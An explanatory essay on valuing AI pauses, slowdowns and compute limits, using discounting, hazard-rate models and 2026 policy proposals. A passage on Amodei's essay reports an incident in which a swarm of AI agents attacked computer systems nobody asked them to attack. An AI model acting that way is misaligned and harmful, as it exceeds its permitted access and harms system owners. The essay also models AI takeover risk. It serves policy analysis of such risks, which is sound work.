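# How to value interventions that only delay a dangerous outcome

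## What does it mean to delay a danger without removing it?

A delay intervention makes a dangerous event happen later without itself making the event safer. Examples include a lockdown that pushes back an epidemic wave and a moratorium on a class of laboratory experiments. For artificial intelligence (AI), the usual candidates are a pause, which stops capability gains for a time; a slowdown, which makes the gains slower; and a limit on compute (the chips, data centres and power that companies use to train and run AI models). Most people who propose such measures are concerned about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

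Delaying a disaster does not by itself prevent it, but it can have three benefits, which should be valued separately. The first comes automatically: people get to live through the interim years, whatever happens afterwards. The other two depend on how people use the time. If they prepare, the risk may be lower when the event comes. Whoever is in charge may also learn something while waiting and choose again, perhaps to abandon the project or to go ahead on better grounds.

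### Pure delay

In the limiting case the date moves and the probability of disaster stays the same. This is pure delay, and economists have a standard way to price it. Let D be the size of a harm and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future cost loses weight compared with the same cost today. A harm n years away then counts as De^(−rn). Putting it off from today by n years saves the difference between D and De^(−rn), which is

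D(1 − e^(−rn)).

At a discount rate of 3%, one year of postponement is worth about 3% of the harm, ten years 26% and fifty years 78%.

Climate economists meet this problem in carbon storage. A forest that holds a tonne of carbon dioxide for fifty years and then burns down has only postponed an emission. Groom and Venmans (2022) treat such storage as a permanent removal today combined with a new emission when the project ends. Their formula also lets the harm per tonne rise at a rate x as the planet warms and the economy grows, so r − x replaces r. With r at 3% and x at 2%, fifty years of storage is worth 39% of a permanent removal, half of what the simple formula gives. Groom and Venmans (2023) conclude in the published version, *The social value of offsets*, that an emitter must store 2 to 3 tonnes for fifty years to offset one tonne of fossil emissions. Their rule of thumb of 2.5 tonnes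 also allows for a 0.5% chance each year that the project fails.

Some earlier economists valued temporary carbon storage as today's carbon price minus the discounted price at the time of release. By this method, storage is worthless if the carbon price rises as fast as the discount rate, and harmful if it rises faster. Groom and Venmans (2024), in *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions*, show that the value is always positive, because each year of storage prevents a year of extra warming and the later release does not undo that. Critics object that temporary storage can never equal permanent removal, since the temperature ends up the same in the long run. Part of the reply, as Groom and Venmans point out, is that temporary storage can have permanent benefits if people learn by doing in the meantime or if cooler decades make a climatic tipping point less likely.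 These gains in knowledge or safety would add to the value of the delay itself.

The same logic applies to extinction, except that the harm is the loss of all the years that would have followed, so delaying it by a year saves exactly that year. If each year of a living world is worth w, the harm D equals w/r, and for a short delay the formula gives roughly w times n. Pure delay gains only the interim years, at their ordinary worth.

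AI also differs from the burning forest because a launch that might bring disaster might also bring enormous benefits, whereas nobody benefits from the fire. A delay holds back both the disaster and the benefits. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argues for going slower in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he also says there that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

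Suppose, then, that advanced AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone on the day it launches, whenever that is. A one-year delay gives everyone an extra year in one case out of five and postpones the benefits in the other four. With eight billion people alive, the expected gain is 1.6 billion years of life. To weigh this gain against the postponed benefits, let a year of life now be worth 1 and a year after a successful launch be worth b. For a person with forty years left to live, and with no discounting, an immediate launch is worth 0.8 × 40 × b, or 32b. A launch one year from now is worth 1 + 0.8 × 39 × b, or 1 + 31.2b. Waiting is better only if b is below 1.25. Anyone who expects AI to make life more than 25% better should therefore reject pure delay at this level of risk, at least if they count only people alive today.

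A very small gain in safety changes that answer. If the year of waiting lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, the later launch is worth 1 + 0.82 × 39 × b, or 1 + 31.98b, and waiting is better for any b below 50. The two-point reduction in risk protects all the decades a person has left, so it outweighs almost any plausible gain from getting the benefits a year sooner.

A delay is worth more if it lets people learn about the risk and choose again. Keep the average risk at 20%, but suppose the year of waiting reveals whether the launch is harmless or has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and that these two situations are equally likely. Let b be 1.5. In the dangerous situation, each year after a launch is worth 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9, which is less than a year of ordinary life, so people would call the launch off. Waiting and then choosing is worth 49.75, compared with 48 for launching at once and 47.8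 for waiting without learning anything. If b were 2, the discovery would be worth nothing, because launching would be the better choice even in the dangerous situation. It would also be worth nothing if nobody had the power to call the launch off.

Few advocates of delay defend pure delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. Pure delay is still a useful benchmark because it shows how much of a measure's value would remain if nobody used the time.

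### Hazard rates, state risk and step risk

A single throw on launch day is too crude a model for dangers that build up over months. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, so a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of disaster of 1 − e^(−H), which for 0.12 is about 11%. A second year at the same rate brings H to 0.24 and the probability to 21%, slightly less than double, because the disaster can happen in the second year only if it did not happen in the first. The 20% of the launch example corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.22.

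Gan splits the hazard by its source, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State risk accrues with the time spent in a dangerous condition, such as having a given AI model in use. If the hazard is 0.005 a month (an invented figure, like the others in this example), it totals 0.09 over eighteen months and 0.15 over thirty, so the longer period raises the probability of disaster from 9% to 14%. Step risk, also called transition risk, comes with each advance to a stronger technology, however fast or slowly developers make it. If moving from today's models to much stronger ones carries a total hazard of 0.2, the probability of disaster from that move is 18% whether it takes eighteen months or thirty.

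These figures show why a slowdown is not automatically safe. If nobody makes the models safer in the meantime, stretching the climb from eighteen months to thirty raises the cumulative hazard from 0.29 to 0.35, and the probability of disaster from 25% to 30%. A pause postpones step risk until it ends, but the models already in use keep adding state risk at 0.005 a month, or 0.06 over twelve months.

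While people wait, they also face a background hazard from all other causes, such as a nuclear war or a natural pandemic. If that hazard is 0.001 a year, a ten-year wait would add a risk of about 1%. Any protection that safety research produces in the extra months has to be weighed against all this. Gan calls the missing number the productivity of safety research and points out that nobody has measured it in units of hazard.

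### Who proposes what

Calls for a delay go back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The current proposals date from the summer of 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called for delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. That same month, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies, by the count of IFP, a Washington think tank, asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, which means slowing it so that safety work can keep up. The employees did not name a date or a speed.

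*How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August, gives the most detailed list of options. It describes four, all of which the US government would impose on US companies. The figures below are the group's own examples, and the last column follows Gan.

| Option | Example figure | What an enforcer would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on better frontier models | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
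| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | How companies classify their compute |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which model does the research |
| A cap on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The hazard itself, as outside assessors judge it |

The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap that needs almost no preparation. Either the compute shares or the rule on older models would follow, and eventually the cap on risk, which the group considers the best regime if assessors are competent, but also the hardest to run well. The example cap is high enough that three companies each running at 1% a month for eighteen months would accumulate a hazard of 0.54, which is a 42% chance of catastrophe. The group acknowledges risks of this size in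 its worked example, which assumes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed and that the US could reduce this to about 40% at best while staying ahead of China.

The group was confident that aggressive pacing should begin around when AI fully automates software engineering. At the time, its members' median dates for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to begin at once, though all wanted pilot programs. On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, to 2027, and on 18 November it published a more concrete plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

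Amodei, the head of a frontier company, joined the argument with an essay in September. Two developments had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies and governments in democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Training would continue under this kind of pacing. Amodei hopes it will provide an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, to be spent on alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

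In the second essay, of 30 November, Amodei turns this into an outline for US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Only the last two are delay interventions, while the others are safety measures that may cause some delay. He still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

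Anthropic has also imposed a small delay on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared it with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law, and noted that Anthropic is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

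Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay, according to the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf himself doubts that the industry should police its own pace, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* similarly argues that democratic processes, and no single laboratory, should settle the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a floor that individual states may exceed, but finds even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

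The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Amodei offers to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver ought to stop. Some arithmetic supports his complaint that the slowdown is too small. If self-improvement ran through six more generations of Anthropic's models, as Häggström supposes, six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most about 12 to 18 months. The actual delay could be shorter because the previous model can still be used for the research during each wait.

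Governments have so far concentrated on oversight. On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an executive order and an Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies signed the voluntary accord, which provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to give it legal force. Such checks could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but they do not themselves delay a dangerous outcome.

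The British initiative of 30 November is similar. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. He called for international agreement on four guardrails but did not ask for a pause. Under these guardrails, humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis during its G20 presidency in 2027.

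In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to prohibit it now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Whether a ban counts as a delay depends on when it would end. A prohibition that lasts until someone can show how to build superintelligence safely is a delay of unknown length, because it ends when a condition is met and not on a set date, as in other proposals. A permanent prohibition, if it held, would remove both the danger and the benefits.

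Others oppose any slowdown. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down leads to deaths that AI could have prevented. The US administration takes a milder position in the same direction. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them at the unveiling of the accord. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Someone can think the danger is serious and still oppose delay. At a fixed risk of 20%, believing that AI will make life more than a quarter better was enough to reject a year of pure delay, and Andreessen expects a far larger improvement than that. But an opponent of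 delay does have to doubt that the year would make the launch even slightly safer.

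## When does waiting lower the total risk?

Postponing a dangerous launch exposes people to other dangers during the wait. Waiting therefore lowers the total risk only while preparation reduces the risk from the launch faster than those other dangers add to it. For a single launch, a short formula gives the point at which waiting stops lowering the total risk. AI companies, however, release a series of increasingly capable models, so a calculation for AI also has to include the danger from the models already in use.

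### A single launch

Suppose people can launch an advanced AI system at any time T, in years from now. Until then they face a background hazard of b a year, so they reach the launch with probability e^(−bT). The launch kills everyone with probability p(T), which falls over time as safety research makes progress. If the launch succeeds, the AI also ends the background hazard, for example by stopping pandemics and preventing wars. The probability that humanity survives all this is

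e^(−bT) × (1 − p(T)).

Waiting slightly longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost per year is b(1 − p), which is the chance that a disaster strikes during the wait, counted only in the cases where the launch would have gone well. The benefit is the yearly fall in p. If safety research removes the remaining risk at a constant rate g, then p(T) = p₀e^(−gT), where p₀ is the risk today, and the benefit is gp. Both terms carry the same factor e^(−bT), which cancels. Waiting pays as long as gp is greater than b(1 − p), or

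p > b/(b + g).

Once the risk has fallen to b/(b + g), people should launch.

If the launch risk starts at 20%, g is 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers the launch risk by 1.9 percentage points and adds less than 0.1 points of background risk. The yearly reduction shrinks as the launch risk falls, and it equals the added background risk when the launch risk reaches 1%, after about 30 years. Waiting that long raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 96%.

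If the background hazard is 1% a year, the turning point comes much sooner, after about 8 years, when the launch risk is 9%. Launching then gives an 84% chance of survival. Waiting the full 30 years would lower that chance to 73%, which is worse than launching at once.

The background hazard is hard to estimate. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) sets today's hazard from all human causes at about 0.1% a year, following a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. Natural catastrophes add almost nothing, since an estimate cited in the paper puts their hazard below one in 870,000 a year. If people faced no other danger, the formula would give a wait of almost a century.

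Some waiting can lower the total risk even if safety research progresses slowly. At a launch risk of 20%, the first months of delay are worthwhile if g, the yearly rate at which research reduces that risk, is more than four times the background hazard b. This threshold is 0.4% a year when the background hazard is 0.1%, and 4% a year when it is 1%.

The formula compares launching now with launching slightly later, so it can miss gains that arrive late. Suppose the risk from launching stays at 20% for ten years while researchers build their tools, and then drops to 5%. Waiting one year would only add exposure to the background hazard, but waiting the full ten would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 94% if that hazard is 0.1% a year.

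Under these assumptions, people should always launch eventually, however dangerous the launch is, because a constant background hazard eventually destroys any civilisation that waits for ever. At 0.1% a year, disaster becomes more likely than survival after about 700 years. The conclusion that people should eventually launch depends on a successful launch ending the background hazard. If the hazard continued afterwards, people would face it whether they launched early or late, so any fall in the launch risk would be worth waiting for.

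The answer also depends on whose survival counts. A government that fears defeat in a war may face a much higher hazard than humanity as a whole. If it puts its own b at 5% a year, its turning point is 33%, so it would launch immediately at a risk of 20%, even when humanity would gain from waiting 30 years. People who want to maximise their own life expectancy need a different calculation, because they age during a long wait.

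### Why faster progress can be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the background hazard itself, and they argue that faster technological progress usually lowers it in the long run. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level brings its own mix of dangers and protections: people may know how to engineer viruses, for instance, but also how to make vaccines. The cumulative hazard is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time civilisation spends there, added up over all levels:

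H = ∫ δ(A) × (dt/dA) dA.

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and dt/dA is the time needed to advance by one unit. If progress is twice as fast, civilisation spends half as long at each level and accumulates half the hazard. Risky technologies arrive sooner, so the world may look more dangerous for some years, but people would have had to live through that stage anyway and now get through it faster.

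All the risk in this model is state risk, so permanent stagnation is the worst policy. Under stagnation, the hazard rate stays above zero forever, so disaster eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The yearly hazard might well be lower than today, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

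Speed helps only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise the cumulative hazard is infinite and disaster is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect a fall because, as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate can then rise for a time and fall later, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use to describe pollution in growing economies. In their model, permanent survival is possible only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer.

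Faster growth brings only modest gains in their own simulation. The hazard is about 0.1% today and rises for about another 25 years before it falls, which gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden leap forward by ten years' worth of growth raises that chance by about 0.7 points, equivalent to lowering cumulative hazard by 0.011. Cutting launch risk from 20% to 18%, the gain from one year of preparation in the earlier example, lowers cumulative hazard by more than twice as much. An acceleration that made AI even slightly less safe could therefore do more harm than good.

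Two assumptions limit what the argument implies for AI. The first is that all technologies speed up or slow down together, including those that protect people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve over time, regardless of technological progress. Suppose the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k and safety measures divide it by (1 + t)². If technology stands still (k = 0), the chance of survival is 37%. It falls to 14% when k is 0.5, where the cumulative hazard is 2, and to zero when k is 1.5, where the cumulative hazard is infinite. Stagnation is therefore safest in this example. Advocates of pacing have a similar case in mind, since they want to slow AI capabilities while safety research continues.

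Waiting can lower the total risk because some protections take time to develop. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out that governments need time to put economic policies and legal rules into effect, and researchers need time to develop vaccines or AI safety methods. Their model can include such work as a chance, at each moment, that a harmful technology becomes a safe one. They let this chance shrink as use spreads, because large-scale harms are harder to repair. A slower rollout then gives people more time to work on the problem and keeps it smaller while they do.

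The other assumption is that governments respond well. In the models where growing wealth makes the world safer, a planner correctly weighs consumption against safety, even if the planner cares little about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reverse the result, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy is far from this ideal. They also say their argument is no reason to leave risky technologies unregulated. In their models, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

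### Does step risk depend on speed?

Whether waiting lowers step risk depends on how the hazard rate responds to the speed of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate rise with speed raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total risk stays the same. This is the usual accounting, in which slowing down adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. It fits a series of experiments if the danger of each one doesn't depend on when someone runs it. A temporary delay then brings no benefit by itself, but a permanent halt does, because nobody runs the remaining experiments.

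If ζ is above 1, rushing makes each step more dangerous, so slowing down can lower the total risk. In the earlier example, slowing from eighteen months to thirty raised the probability of disaster from 25% to 30%. If ζ is 2, the same slowdown cuts the step risk from 0.2 to 0.12, and the probability of disaster falls slightly, to 24%. At a ζ of about 1.7, the slowdown leaves the probability unchanged. With ζ at 2, the safest duration is about 27 months, because beyond that the added state risk outweighs the reduction in step risk.

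There are reasons to expect ζ to be above 1 for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how a self-sustaining acceleration could squeeze several generations of progress into a short period. Regulators, courts and infrastructure might fall behind, political elites might gain temporary power that they could use to capture institutions, and misaligned AI might create bigger risks. These arguments do not establish that ζ is as high as 1.7.

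Good policy can offset some of this danger. If governments have already begun to limit risk and respond optimally to faster progress, a brief acceleration raises the risk only when ζ exceeds a threshold greater than 1. With the values Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, the threshold is 5. They warn that the model probably exaggerates this effect, because in it one precaution protects against many experiments at once. That is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to catch pandemics early, but not for safety equipment, which each laboratory needs separately.

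The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite if step risk rises more than in proportion to speed, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Permanent stagnation is therefore not the safest path in the model, but a temporary slowdown may still lower the risk if progress is faster than the safest rate.

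### A model of pausing AI

Gan applies the same accounting to AI and adds safety research. The model begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. At full speed this takes 18 months, and progress accelerates because compute keeps growing and better AIs speed up research on their successors.

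The company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Its usual shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against the current model and all later ones. The hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of a model at capability F, and k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard. Extra compute for safety has diminishing returns: raising its share from 5% to 100%, twenty times as much, makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast.

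Gan assumes that more capable models are much more dangerous, so three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months. At full speed, state hazard and step hazard are equal throughout.

A pause stops capability research for a while, after which the company continues at the same pace as before. Let w be the current model's state hazard per month during the pause, A the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead, and m the rate at which a month of safety research reduces all later hazard. A short pause lowers the total risk if

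m × A > w.

The left side is the future hazard that a month of research removes, and the right side is the hazard that people face during that month. The formula for a single launch is the same comparison, with the background hazard in place of w. A pause is most useful when the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead, so its value depends on when it starts.

At the start of the period, w is 0.00235 a month, A is 1.386 and m is 0.0861, so each month of pausing lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.117. The calculation for a twelve-month pause follows.

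1. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.
2. Each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Twelve months multiply it by e^(−12 × 0.0861), or 0.356.
3. The hazard after the pause falls from 1.386 to 0.493.
4. The current model adds 0.018 while people wait. This is less than twelve times 0.00235 because research makes that model safer too.
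5. The total is 0.511, which gives a 40% probability of catastrophe.

Gan assumes the drop from 75% to 40%. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and the 40% refers to its cap on risk. Gan models that cap as a twelve-month pause without compute growth, then sets the productivity of safety research so that the risk comes out at 40%. The calculation therefore shows that the research would have to remove 8.3% of later hazard every month to produce this drop. That is 64% in a year, far more than the roughly 10% a year in the launch example.

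Applying the same formula to less productive research gives these results for a twelve-month pause at the start:

| Later hazard removed per month | Total cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (the value Gan uses) | 0.511 | 40% |
| 4.2% | 0.849 | 57% |
| 2.1% | 1.096 | 67% |
| 0.8% (the rate in the launch example) | 1.281 | 72% |
| None | 1.415 | 76% |

The pause breaks even if a month of research removes about 0.17% of later hazard, one fiftieth of the value that Gan uses. So an early pause probably helps in this scenario, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The ordinary background hazard hardly matters here because, at 0.1% a year, it is about 0.008% a month, far below the state hazard of even the first model.

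Many people also put the full-speed risk much lower than 75%. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of extreme outcomes between 5% and 10%. These figures cover different events and periods from the 18-month scenario, so the comparison is rough. A lower risk makes the benefit of a pause smaller, but does not by itself change whether the pause reduces risk, because dividing every hazard by the same number leaves the comparison between m × A and w unchanged. If the pause cuts the cumulative hazard in the same proportion, it lowers a 25% risk to 10%, a 10% risk to about 4% and a 5% risk to about 2%. These are reductions of 15, 6 and 3 percentage points, compared with 35 when the risk is 75%, while the downsides of a year's delay stay the same.

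The model also leaves out any danger after the climb ends, on the assumption that an AI still under human control can help align its successors. If danger continued, early safety research would have more future hazard to reduce, and a pause would be worth more. A pause would be worth less if early findings were useless for later AI models.

### When safety research achieves nothing

A slowdown can raise the total risk even when a short early pause would do little harm. Gan shows this with the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute. Under these minimums, capability research drops from 50% of compute to 7.7%, and the climb in capability takes 30 months instead of 18.

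If safety research produces no protection, the step hazard stays at 0.693, while the state hazard rises from 0.693 to about 0.93. The probability of catastrophe therefore rises from 75% to about 80.4%. The increase is fairly small because most of the extra months come early, when the models are least dangerous.

The 5.4-point increase depends on the scenario. If the full-speed climb takes 36 months, the same kind of rule raises the risk by 1.7 points. In both cases Gan rescales the hazards so that the full-speed risk remains 75%. If the original hazards stay in place and safety research fails, the full-speed risk is already 99.6%, and the slowdown adds 0.24 points.

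Other rules respond differently to weak safety research. The following figures from Gan are percentage-point changes in the probability of catastrophe, relative to a full-speed risk of 75%.

| Rule | Productivity as in the main scenario | A quarter of that | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Only older models may help with AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
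| More compute for safety, no slowdown | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |

Minimum shares work well even with fairly weak research, because they combine the delay with much more safety work. But at one hundredth of the main scenario's research productivity, they raise the risk by 4.6 points. The rule on older models is riskier because it mainly slows the last part of the climb, when the models in use are most dangerous, and requires no additional safety research. It lowers the risk slightly in the main scenario but raises it at a quarter of that scenario's research productivity.

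A pause at the start is an exception if compute keeps growing during the pause. The company can then move through the later, more dangerous levels faster, so the pause lowers the modelled risk even if safety research makes no progress. This result requires a ζ of 1. If faster steps are more dangerous, moving faster after the pause could cancel the reduction in risk.

In this model, moving compute from customers to safety research cannot raise the risk as long as it doesn't slow capability research, because companies spend no extra time with dangerous models. If the safety research fails, the only loss is the service customers would have received.

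## How long should people alive today be willing to wait?

In the earlier launch example, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity had its best chance of survival if it waited about 30 years, but many people alive today would die before then. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would be best for everyone alive today. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and sets aside the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of possible future people. On his assumptions, the best delay is usually less than ten years and often zero.

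### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk of death keeps adding up. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon but might die before then. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them.

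In the simplest version, people either launch now or never. Bostrom takes the average person to have 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live about 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if

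(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

A more general rule allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after it, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%.

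These very high limits depend on the assumption that aligned AI would end ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if all 60 years were also twice as good. Bostrom supports the assumption mainly by citing earlier writing on what nanomedicine and advanced AI might do. He calls 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But he told a reader on the forum LessWrong, where he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate a point. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) later presented 1,400 years as something AI could eventually achieve.

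Another reader asked who would get the treatment, and suggested that only billionaires might live for 1,400 years. An average can hide this problem. If the therapies reached one person in ten, life expectancy after the launch would average 176 years and the limit would still be 77%, even though nine people in ten would take the risk and gain no extra years.

Another objection, raised by a reader, is that the rule rates two very different gambles equally because life expectancy is the same in both. In one, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies. In the other, a random 97% of people are certain to die so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. The reader thought most people would find the second gamble horrible, and argued that the first is worse because it would probably leave nobody to continue the human race. Bostrom replied that 97% is the risk at which launching stops raising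 life expectancy, and that he does not mean it as an acceptable risk. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people in a lottery differently from allowing technology to progress.

### The best launch date

The 97% limit applies only when the alternative is never to launch. If safety research keeps lowering the risk, people may do better by launching later. Bostrom models this choice much like the earlier calculation for a single launch, but he replaces the background hazard with people's own death rate and aims to maximise years of life.

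Suppose the launch risk p falls at a constant rate g, and consider one more year of waiting. The risk falls by about gp. People also live through the year itself, which is worth a fraction m₁ of the long life they hope for, since that life lasts 1/m₁ years. On the other side, a fraction m₀ of them die during the year, and each of these people loses a chance of 1 − p of reaching the long life. Waiting pays as long as

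gp + m₁ > m₀(1 − p),

which is the same as

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g).

People should launch once the risk has fallen to the value on the right. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is 18.6%. (Because g is a continuous rate, removing 10% a year makes g 10.5%.) The threshold is much higher than the 1% for humanity's survival in the earlier example because a person's chance of dying in a given year, 2.5% in this model, is 25 times the background hazard.

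If the risk starts at 50%, reaching the threshold takes 9.4 years. Launching at that point gives people alive today an average of about 910 more years, compared with 700 for launching immediately. About a fifth of them would die during the wait. Waiting 30 years would lower the launch risk to 2%, but more than half of today's population would be dead by then, and the average would drop to about 670 years.

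The formula gives these waits for other starting risks and rates of safety progress:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
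| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

They match Bostrom's own table except for the 31 years, where he prints 14.3. A reader who recoded the model found the misprint.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the starting risk is 50% and progress cuts it by 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk, but ordinary deaths lower people's chance of reaching the long life by about 1.2 points, so waiting isn't worthwhile even at first. At 90% a year, waiting is very worthwhile at first, but research removes most of the risk within two years. Rates in between favour the longest waits, because each year of waiting keeps bringing a worthwhile reduction in risk for a long time.

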